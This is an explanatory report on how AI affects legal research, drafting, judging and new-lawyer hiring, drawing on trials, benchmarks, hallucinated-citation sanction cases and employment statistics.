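AI made the students faster at five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports time savings of 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Quality improved on four tasks, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, but neither tool improved the contract.

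The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, but these don't necessarily mean AI removed most of the work. Someone who finishes a task in 37% less time gets through 59% more work per hour, and better quality can raise measured productivity further. If AI took 37% off the 24-hour statute review priced earlier, the associate would still need about 15 hours.

That doesn't refute Roberts, because the students spent much of their time thinking about a client's problem and writing. In a statute review, more time goes to finding and reading laws, where AI can save the most. Savings vary a lot between kinds of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares this trial with three others on complex tasks, and in one of those, AI cut the time students spent on academic writing by 64.5%.

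A 2026 trial at Minnesota came somewhat closer to legal research. About 100 students had to draw together a set of legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and then revise a memo. One group used AI for the first step, and its work was 50% to 70% better and took less time, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Everyone used AI for the final revision, where it was less reliable. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A firm might get more from AI by using it to gather and compare the law than by having it polish a good associate's analysis.

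The researchers still gave the students their sources, but an associate doing a statute review has to find them. So although the trial is good evidence about comparing laws, it is weak evidence about searching for them.

A third trial tested a custom tool for reviewing default judgments in debt cases, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports significant gains in both speed and accuracy. The tool highlights and cites the relevant text so reviewers can check it themselves. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, highlighting reduced their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A statute review tool should probably also take the associate straight to the relevant text of each law.

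AI models have clearly improved across these trials. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested GPT-4 and found that it made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. Quality improved more with o1-preview and still more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the tasks differed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the models. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, so the trials probably understate what a student could do with AI today.

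### How AI compares with lawyers on legal research

Trials measure how much AI helps a person. Benchmarks measure what AI can do alone, and a few include lawyers for comparison.

In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers from an American firm. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Evaluators scored the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

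The lawyers lost many points because their answers were brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organizations, they scored 18% because they left out most of the exceptions, which the AI products explained at length. The lawyers did better when a question depended on knowing how clients talk. When one question described a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers saw that it concerned securities, while some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question.

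Most participants did worse when a question covered more than one state, by an average of 14 points. The only fifty-state question asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial help. The reference answer was three, including Colorado, which had just repealed its rule. One specialist product timed out, and none of the specialist products found all three. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited an article instead of the laws. The lawyers scored 55%.

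A single question is weak evidence, and Vals AI didn't use any product's special features for fifty-state searches. It also let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. But the result fits the LaborBench findings. In 2025, this was one of the worst tasks to trust to an ordinary AI product, and people found it hard too.

Scores on a newer test are much lower because the marking is stricter. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen AI models 413 expert-written research questions and tools for searching the web and court decisions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of them fully right. An answer earns credit only if it includes every required point and its sources check out. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper that uses the same benchmark, reports an average of more than nine required points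 per question and a three-hour time limit.

Under that rule, a model can get most points right and still fail most questions. If each question had about nine points and a model got each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer only about 43% of the questions perfectly. The lawyers in the 2025 test, who tended to leave things out, might have struggled too. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, so 42.9% is already somewhat out of date. Strict marking is still realistic for a firm, because the research isn't finished if a partner has to find and fix one wrong point in nine.

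Drafting now has a similar test, released by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and modeled on how large firms assign work. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that the AI gets an instruction and a client's files and must produce a document for review. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a separate version with 120 private tasks, from mergers to bankruptcy, that also gives credit only when a document meets every requirement. Vals AI runs a third version and warns that its results aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's, so a score on "Harvey's benchmark" means little unless the seller says which version produced it.

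### How much of "days to minutes" is measured?

The "days" figure is plausible, though nobody has measured it precisely. The Labor Department's lawyers cover 101 points in a little over six months, or more than one working day of the whole team's time per point. The San Francisco estimate of 8.5 to 13 hours is for a single city and extrapolates from two people's pace over two hours.

The researchers measured only the search time, which was 20 minutes for San Francisco and, by their calculation, about 50 for a fifty-state question. They had defined the question and set up the filters beforehand. Afterward, someone still has to look for regulations, correct the table and decide what it means for the client.

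Checking the AI's answers could take longer than the rest of the review. For all 50 states, it would take just over four hours at five minutes a state, close to the figure in the earlier pricing example, or twelve and a half hours at fifteen minutes a state. A "yes" is quick to check because the system cites the law, but a "no" has no citation, so an associate who wants to be sure has to search that state's code again, which is the job the AI was supposed to replace. In Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a senior associate describes a junior colleague who spent more time double-checking an AI analysis than the AI had saved.

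Roberts is already right about rough first answers, provided the firm has a system as good as STARA. For advice that a client will rely on, AI probably cuts the work from several days to between half a day and two days. It would save more time if future systems missed so few laws that lawyers could stop rechecking every "no."

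## How do AI's mistakes compare with a young lawyer's?

Nobody seems to have measured how often junior associates get legal research wrong, so Roberts's remark that AI makes mistakes "but so do young lawyers" is hard to test directly. The closest comparison comes from the unemployment insurance test, where the humans were government specialists. For at least 135 of the 1,647 questions, their tables left out laws that exist, an error rate of at least 8%. STARA was also wrong on about 8% after the researchers corrected the official answers.

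Even if AI and an associate made mistakes at the same rate, they wouldn't be interchangeable, because a supervisor also needs to know which mistakes to expect and how long they take to find. AI often makes one mistake that young lawyers almost never make.

### Four kinds of error

That mistake is the invented authority, a citation to a case or law that does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report in *Who Checks the Citations?* that someone without a lawyer in a Nevada lawsuit cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)," which matches no real case. They found an example from as early as 2009, but such inventions were rare before AI. They are also easy to catch, because a lawyer can type the citation into a legal database and see within a minute or so whether the case exists, without having to understand it.

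It takes longer to catch a real authority that the writer has misdescribed. In a Pennsylvania dispute, a lawyer cited a genuine 2007 decision for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must show, but the decision doesn't discuss the point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a citation passes KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a decision is still good law. Someone skimming the decision may also miss the error, because the case often concerns a related subject, so someone has to read it properly.

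Outdated law is sometimes easier to spot. STARA reported a method for calculating benefits in Indiana, but the statute applies it only to claims filed before July 2012, so anyone who opened the cited text could see the problem. People get dates wrong too. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies* (Weber-Fares, Cochlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a published study of overdose deaths that used the wrong starting dates for some state laws. The study's critics argued that this and other flaws undermined its main conclusions.

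Omissions take the most work to catch because there is no citation to look up. An associate has to search the state's code again, preferably with different words, since the same ones would probably miss the law a second time. STARA made 69 of these errors, and Afane and colleagues traced 24 of them to two questions, one about part-time work and one about nonprofit employers. A checker who guessed that these two questions were risky would have found about a third of the missing laws without repeating the whole survey.

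### How often AI gets the law wrong

AI invents far fewer citations than it did in 2023, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fake if the case didn't exist or its name belonged to a different case. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

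Even a low rate of fake citations adds up over a whole document. If every citation has the same chance of being fake, independent of the others, a brief with twenty citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so these figures may not describe what a lawyer would get today.

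Retrieval makes legal AI products less likely to invent a source, but it doesn't stop them from misdescribing one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study defined hallucination broadly to include answers whose sources didn't support them. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, so current products are probably better.

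### Fake citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. On 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

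Most of the people responsible were not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. But entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but he largely credits the decline to better AI and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. The errors may instead have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form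 of false quotations or false statements of law.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates a rate of one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Courts therefore seldom catch one, but we can't tell from this rate how often AI-assisted briefs contain them, because nobody knows how many of those cases involved AI.

Large firms have been caught too. In May 2025 a special master, appointed by a court to handle part of a lawsuit, sanctioned K&L Gates, one of the biggest American firms, and the smaller firm Ellis George. Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts* reproduces his decision. The firms had not checked the citations in their brief, and after he raised a problem they sent him a revised version that was still defective. He threw out the briefs and refused the orders the firms had requested. He also imposed a penalty of about $31,000,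 according to PointOne's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Docs Surge*.

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit considered a case in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they first corrected the filing. Both accounts come from Vaquill.

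### How often do junior lawyers get it wrong?

Partners correct associates' work every day, so a firm could measure how associates' mistakes compare with AI's, but none seems to have published the results. The best substitute evidence comes from researchers who turn laws into data.

*Anti-poverty policy and health* (Komro, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) covers tax credits for low-paid workers in all fifty states. Two trained legal researchers independently answered a random fifth of the questions about those laws and disagreed on fewer than 10%. In an Australian project, *Mapping and analysis of laws influencing built environments for walking and cycling*, two researchers disagreed on 5.5% of items for the first state or territory. The rate was 2.3% after they clarified their instructions and covered two more.

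Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because two people can make the same mistake, and when they disagree, one of them may well be right. Komro's team had a senior attorney settle disagreements, yet government researchers still found anomalies when they updated the data in 2020. The people who did the original work were more like careful research staff than tired associates working to a deadline, so a junior associate's error rate could easily be higher.

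Practicing lawyers make mistakes too. They scored below the AI products in the Vals AI research test, though those lawyers weren't necessarily beginners. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation typos that people had made in federal appeals briefs filed before 2022. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* argues that AI became more dangerous as it improved, because people stopped double-checking it.

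AI and people probably also differ in the pattern of their errors. Westlaw AI wrongly listed 20 states as allowing officials to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, partly because it repeatedly misread laws about child support. An associate could make the same mistake, but might notice it while working through the states. Consistent mistakes are easier to fix, because a partner who finds one can look for it everywhere. Lexis+ AI was less predictable, and changed 12 of its 24 answers when the researchers asked about fewer states at a time.

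### Who answers for a mistake?

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. Other documents don't require that certification, but the lawyer still owes the client competent advice.

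In Utah, an unlicensed law clerk at a firm asked ChatGPT for help with a petition, and it supplied a case that didn't exist. The firm's lawyers filed the petition without reviewing it, and the matter ended with a $1,000 penalty, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The lawyers said they hadn't known the clerk had used AI, but they would have had the same duty to check the petition if the clerk had invented the case without it.

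The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organization of lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt into their own binding rules. The model rules require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the people who help them. In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of one rule, and its comments on that rule now cover services that rely on technology. Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, tells managers to set clear policies on AI and says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell a partner whether to spend four hours or sixteen on a particular review.

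A lawyer who had little time to check a brief can also be held responsible for it. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated citations. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge spared him and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

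So Roberts's comparison describes a supervisor's duties fairly well, but it is less helpful on how to carry them out. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) point out that an AI agent has no license to lose, and that the conduct rules don't directly address software that chooses its own next steps. Meyers, who runs the law firm Akerman, and Adler, who directs its AI governance, argue that lawyers now have to supervise a series of decisions. In a statute review, those would include which keywords the system used and whether it looked at regulations.

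### When does AI still save time?

AI is worth using for a task only if this total is smaller for AI than for a person doing the work:

Time to do the work + time to check it + expected cost of the errors that remain

The expected cost of an error is its likelihood multiplied by the damage it would do. A 5% chance of a $20,000 fine, for example, has an expected cost of $1,000. We can convert hours to dollars by valuing an associate's time at $250 an hour, as in the earlier pricing example. In that example, a fifty-state review took 24 hours by hand, or about 29 minutes a state.

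Suppose 25 states have the law in question, and the AI performs as well as STARA did on the corrected answers. It would list about 24 states, including one or two that don't have the law, and miss about three that do. The search takes 50 minutes, and an associate spends ten minutes checking each citation. A more cautious associate would also search the 26 unlisted states by hand, at 29 minutes each.

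| Method | Hours | Cost at $250 an hour | Laws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate does everything by hand | 24 | $6,000 | Unknown |
| AI searches, associate checks the laws it found | 4.8 | $1,200 | About 3 |
| AI searches, associate also searches the other 26 states | 17.3 | $4,300 | Probably fewer than 3 |

If the associate would also have missed three laws by hand, using AI with a quick check saves $4,800 with no more missed laws. If the associate would have missed none, it saves money only when the expected cost of a missed law is below about $1,600. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many laws junior lawyers miss, and data on that is missing. The Labor Department's omissions suggest that an associate would miss some.

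Searching the other 26 states costs about $3,100. If that search found all three missing laws, it would be worth doing when each missed law had an expected cost above roughly $1,000. A company with employees in every state and large fines at stake should do it, but one that only wants a rough idea of where to open an office could skip it. A weaker tool would make the second search almost necessary, because at Lexis+ AI's recall of 29%, the first search would miss about 18 of the 25 states.

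Penalties from judges push lawyers to check more. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because failing to check is now worse for them than checking. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) reports that in 2025 American courts imposed financial penalties in 97 of the 524 cases in Charlotin's database, most often between $1,000 and $5,000, and referred 59 for possible discipline. The biggest American penalty involving a lawyer was about $110,000, by Vaquill's count.

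But that argument is weaker for statute reviews. An opponent has every reason to check the citations in a court brief, while a fifty-state memo usually goes to a client who trusts it. If the memo misses a law, the client may not find out until a state fines it years later, or may never find out. Firms may therefore check these memos less than they should, and this would not show up in Charlotin's database.

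### Is checking a job for beginners?

Junior lawyers can do much of the work of checking AI's output. In *Protocol for creating a dataset of U.S. state alcohol-related firearm laws 2000–2022*, law students receive detailed training, then read and classify each statute. An experienced attorney repeats the work and settles any disagreements. A junior associate could similarly open every citation in an AI-generated table, compare the quotations with the sources and look for expiry dates.

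Software is starting to take over some of this too. Weber-Fares and colleagues describe tests at Temple University in which AI, used as a second reader of statutes, matched human answers more than 90% of the time for some jurisdictions. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI to find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer false alarms (76% of its warnings were correct) but found only 63% of the errors. For now, a person has to check the warnings and much of what the software doesn't flag.

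Other checks need knowledge that beginners often lack. A speaker at an ABA technology conference warned that AI might supply case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, the ABA Journal reports. A new lawyer may not know that different state appeals courts cover the two cities. Someone who has worked on unemployment law for years might find it odd if AI turned up no rule on part-time work in a state, and search again.

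However, experience doesn't guarantee care. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A fifty-state review would probably work best if an experienced lawyer picked the states that need a second search and a beginner did the searching. The more the firm trusts the AI, the less work the beginner would have. In the example, checking only the laws the AI found would take four hours, while checking those laws and searching all the other states would take sixteen and a half, about two-thirds of the original job.

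## Does AI also reach the work of partners and judges?

Roberts thought it would reach both. Software can already estimate a client's chance of winning, which is part of what clients pay partners to do, and language models decide some mock cases more consistently than judges do. It is much less clear whether real judges will defer to a machine's opinion.

According to The Gentle Light, Roberts cautioned at Rice that judges may feel pressure when AI gives the probability of a case's outcome. Genova extends the point to partners, who may feel pushed toward whatever move the software predicts will win, and says Roberts described a period of four to five years before things could get tough for young lawyers. The law professor Josh Blackman, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the closest wording on judges. He reports that Roberts called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge" and suggested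 that it will take a "great deal" of it to go against an AI's answer.

Judges may need courage to rule against a computer program's estimate. Federal judges have their jobs for life, but they might still have to explain that choice if the ruling turns out badly, and state judges facing an election have more to lose.

Roberts spoke about AI in the courts long before he warned about its effect on young lawyers. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) describes an April 2017 interview in which Roberts was asked whether he could foresee smart machines helping with fact-finding or even judicial decisions. He replied, "It's a day that's here." His 2023 report predicted that human judges would remain but that AI would significantly affect their work, particularly in trial courts (Fortune, 2024).

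### Why this matters to beginners

If AI takes over only routine work, beginners could spend less time on statute reviews and move sooner to questions of judgment, such as whether a client should sue and what to offer in a settlement. If AI also takes over much of the judgment, they will have fewer senior jobs to move up to.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, describes how AI might advance from courtroom interpreting to writing briefs, and then to drafting opinions for judges to review. If judges kept adopting its drafts, Volokh argues, it would make sense to let it decide cases itself, just as firms promote associates whose judgment they trust to partner. In his test, experts mark the AI's work alongside that of about ten average performers, without knowing which came from a machine. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

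Firms promote associates who are better than average, but under Volokh's test the software only has to be as good as the average person it would replace. It would probably also cost much less.

### How software predicts a case

To build a traditional prediction program, researchers collect decided cases and record who won each one, along with features that might matter, such as the court, the type of claim and the lower court's decision. The program calculates how much each feature has tended to raise or lower a party's chances, then uses this to estimate the chances in a new case. In the simplest version, if plaintiffs won 140 of 200 similar cases, the program estimates the next plaintiff's chance at 70%.

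The program also has to work on cases that were not in the collection. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes this problem in a model designed to mirror the Supreme Court. Making the model bigger would improve its raw accuracy but might cause more errors on cases it had not seen, because a big model can fit coincidences in past cases as well as real patterns.

Blackman was an early builder of such programs. In 2009 he launched FantasySCOTUS, a league in which people predict Supreme Court decisions, and the best players got up to 85% right. From 2014 he and his colleagues developed an algorithm that reached about 70% accuracy around 2016, as he recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*. He calls that nearly as accurate as the best players, though fifteen points is a wide gap. The Court also reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews, so someone who always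 guessed "reverse" would do fairly well. Blackman says an AI agent can now predict a case far more accurately than his algorithm could, without the hours of preparation, but he gives no figure.

A probability is useful to an adviser if it is calibrated, meaning that plaintiffs win about 70% of the cases to which the program gives a 70% chance. Even then, it can't show whether a particular client will be among the 30% who lose. It may also leave out things that are not in the file, such as a witness who will do badly under questioning. And because most lawsuits settle, the decided cases behind the estimate may be unlike the partner's case.

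The same number should be much less useful to a judge. A 70% chance that the plaintiff will win is a forecast of what a court will do, not a 70% chance that the plaintiff is right. A judge who simply followed the forecast would rule for every plaintiff given a 70% chance, including the three in ten who would otherwise have lost. If many judges did this, the forecasts would start to come true because judges were following them, and those rulings would become data for the next version of the program.

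### A settlement at 70%

Suppose a client has a 70% chance of winning $1 million at trial, and each side would spend $150,000 on the trial. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers whoever wins. On average, the trial is worth this much to the client:

0.70 × $1,000,000 − $150,000 = $550,000

At trial, the defendant would lose $700,000 on average and spend another $150,000, for a total of $850,000. Any settlement between $550,000 and $850,000 is therefore better for both sides, on average, than a trial. Each ten-point change in the probability moves both ends of that range by $100,000, so an unreliable estimate can be expensive.

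Now suppose the two sides' lawyers disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning. The plaintiff's lawyer puts it at 90%, which makes $750,000 the lowest acceptable offer. The defendant's lawyer puts it at 40% and won't advise paying more than $550,000, so they go to trial. If both had trusted the same program's estimate of 70%, they could have settled. Clients would probably welcome that, but an early settlement removes the document review and trial preparation that associates would have done.

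The partner still has work to do here, because the $550,000 is an average, and the client will end up either $850,000 ahead or $150,000 behind. A large company can absorb the loss, but a small business that would close if it lost might sensibly settle for $450,000. Another client might refuse a generous offer because it wants a public ruling. A partner has to learn these things from the client and then take responsibility for the advice. A partner who recommends a trial against the software's estimate, and loses, will have to explain that advice to the client.

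### Language models as judges

Researchers have started to test language models on making legal decisions as well as forecasting them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment was a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it.

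Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. For the judges it was the other way around. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Thirty-one judges are few for an experiment with four versions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But Posner said in a lecture in April 2026 that the pattern had held in other experiments. In one, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. That is impressive, but such a question suits AI because it usually has an answer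 that follows from a known rule, and a judge might well have a law clerk research it first. Where the rule is flexible, some of the judges' inconsistency may also reflect discretion the law allows them.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the war crimes experiment. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes GPT-4o as a competent judge that is less influenced by sympathy than real judges are. Posner and Saran themselves argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a person can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, enjoyed another part of their argument, that GPT-4o decided nearly as the students did and so must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do.

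This argument assumes that experience has taught judges when to depart from a rule. It may have, but a defendant who lost an appeal because the judge found him unlikeable would have a fair complaint, and we can't tell from the experiment which departures from precedent were wise.

Writing a judgment seems to be harder for AI than reaching a result, at least when experts do the marking. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners, who included experienced board members, warned that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." When another language model did the grading, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

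In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), by contrast, respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones on key dimensions. They praised the structure and professional language of Anthropic's Claude 3 and sometimes mistook its work for a person's. Both studies used models that are now out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. Their disagreement is still relevant to Volokh's test, which relies on how persuasive an opinion is. Polished writing can persuade people who don't check the reasoning, so the choice of evaluators matters a lot.

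### AI in real courts

Posner said in the lecture that surveys suggest most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026) found that 38% of the federal judges surveyed used AI daily or weekly outside work. The judges were evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

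The idea of AI deciding cases has come up at the Supreme Court, though as a joke. Blackman reported that Justice Samuel Alito asked a lawyer during an argument about arbitration, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?" The lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, who had previously used Claude to automate a Supreme Court argument, said no, and the transcript records laughter.

AI may decide real disputes outside the courts first. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for this. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who is working on an AI decision-maker. It would make mistakes, as judges do, but it would not be overloaded with cases. Experienced lawyers often serve as arbitrators, so AI could take over this senior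 legal work without any change to the courts.

### Will people defer to the machine?

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, gives some support to Roberts's worry. R Street Institute says this bias led federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey to issue rulings with made-up quotes, misstated case outcomes and allegations that did not exist. The judges withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors. But these judges failed to check a text, which is different from following a forecast and ruling against the party they thought should win. No published experiment seems to show judges deferring to a forecast in this way.

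*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to one of three groups. One got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another got AI and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. How much judges rely on AI therefore depends partly on their training, which could also cover when to reject the AI's answers.

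The reply to Roberts is that judges are already under influences they don't notice. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to lawyers, cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing affected their decisions. Anchoring means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate toward it, and framing means that the wording of a question changes the answer. The order in which judges hear evidence can also influence them, according to research described by Wills. An AI that pointed out such influences could make rulings fairer.

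But the anchoring study also supports Roberts's side, because a 70% estimate at the top of a case file could pull a judge's decision toward it. To check for bias without this risk, a court could have judges write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer.

Consistency is the other main argument for AI judging. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country in which a state-run language model applies the laws and can tell people in advance how it would rule. That would be convenient for clients, who now pay partners to predict what a judge will do. But the model's errors would also be consistent, so one misreading of a statute could affect every case in the country that involves it.

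For now, most resistance is to letting AI make the final decision. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. They study a compromise in which a person consults the algorithm but keeps the final authority, which protects litigants only if that person is willing to overrule the algorithm.

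Posner also expects judges to stay but to rely more on AI behind the scenes. One of his reasons is that the arguments a language model gives may not be what produced its answer. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Overruling the software is probably harder for a beginner than for a judge. A second-year associate who thinks the software's estimate of a 70% chance should be 40% has to tell a partner, who may already have given the client the higher figure. The associate also has very little experience to support the lower one.

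## Are fewer new lawyers being hired?

Yes, but so far few graduates have gone without work as a result. The US law school class of 2025 took about 2,700 fewer jobs than the class of 2024, but it also had about 2,700 fewer graduates, so the share who found work was the second highest on record. One count shows that the largest law firms hired 7.5% fewer new lawyers, while another shows no change. The job market will face a harder test in 2027 and 2028, when larger classes graduate.

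### Fewer jobs for a smaller class

Almost every American law school tells the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), an association of legal careers advisers and recruiters, what its graduates are doing about ten months after they leave. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) gives the latest figures, for 16 March 2026, the day before Roberts spoke at Rice. On that day 92.8% of the class of 2025 had jobs, a share that only the class of 2024 had beaten. A record 84.6% of the class of 2025 had jobs that require or anticipate admission to the bar, which in practice means jobs as lawyers. Of those with jobs, 6.7% were looking for a different one, the lowest share NALP has recorded.

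The numbers behind these percentages are less cheerful.

| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Graduates whose status NALP knows | 37,815 | 35,139 | −7.1% |
| Graduates with jobs | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Graduates with lawyers' jobs | about 31,900 | 29,735 | −6.7% |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 points |

The second row comes from NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report* and from Gray, Taylor and Poulis (2025), in *Disparate Outcomes*, a presentation on the class of 2024. NALP uses that row to calculate the employment rate, because schools lose touch with some graduates:

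32,619 ÷ 35,139 = 92.8%

If the class had been as large as 2024's and had found the same number of jobs, the rate would have been about 86%:

32,619 ÷ 37,815 = 86.3%

By the same method, about 79% of graduates would have had lawyers' jobs, well short of a record.

This calculation is somewhat too harsh because it assumes that a class with 2,676 more graduates would have found no more jobs. Some would have opened their own offices or taken jobs that small firms had trouble filling. Still, James Leipold, who ran NALP for more than 18 years and now advises the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), argues in *The Job Market for New Law Grads Has Always Been About Supply* that a larger class would have had "considerably weaker" results.

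A more hopeful reading of the table is that the number of jobs fell because the class was smaller. NALP counts the jobs that graduates took, and a smaller class will take fewer jobs even if employers want as many beginners as ever. At the 2024 employment rate, the class of 2025 would have taken about 32,800 jobs, only about 200 more than it did. We can't tell from the totals alone how much of the fall came from employers, but the breakdown by employer helps.

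### Which employers cut back

| Employer | Jobs taken by the class of 2025 | Change in number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 19,869 | −941 | −4.5% |
| Government | 3,908 | about −670 | −14.6% |
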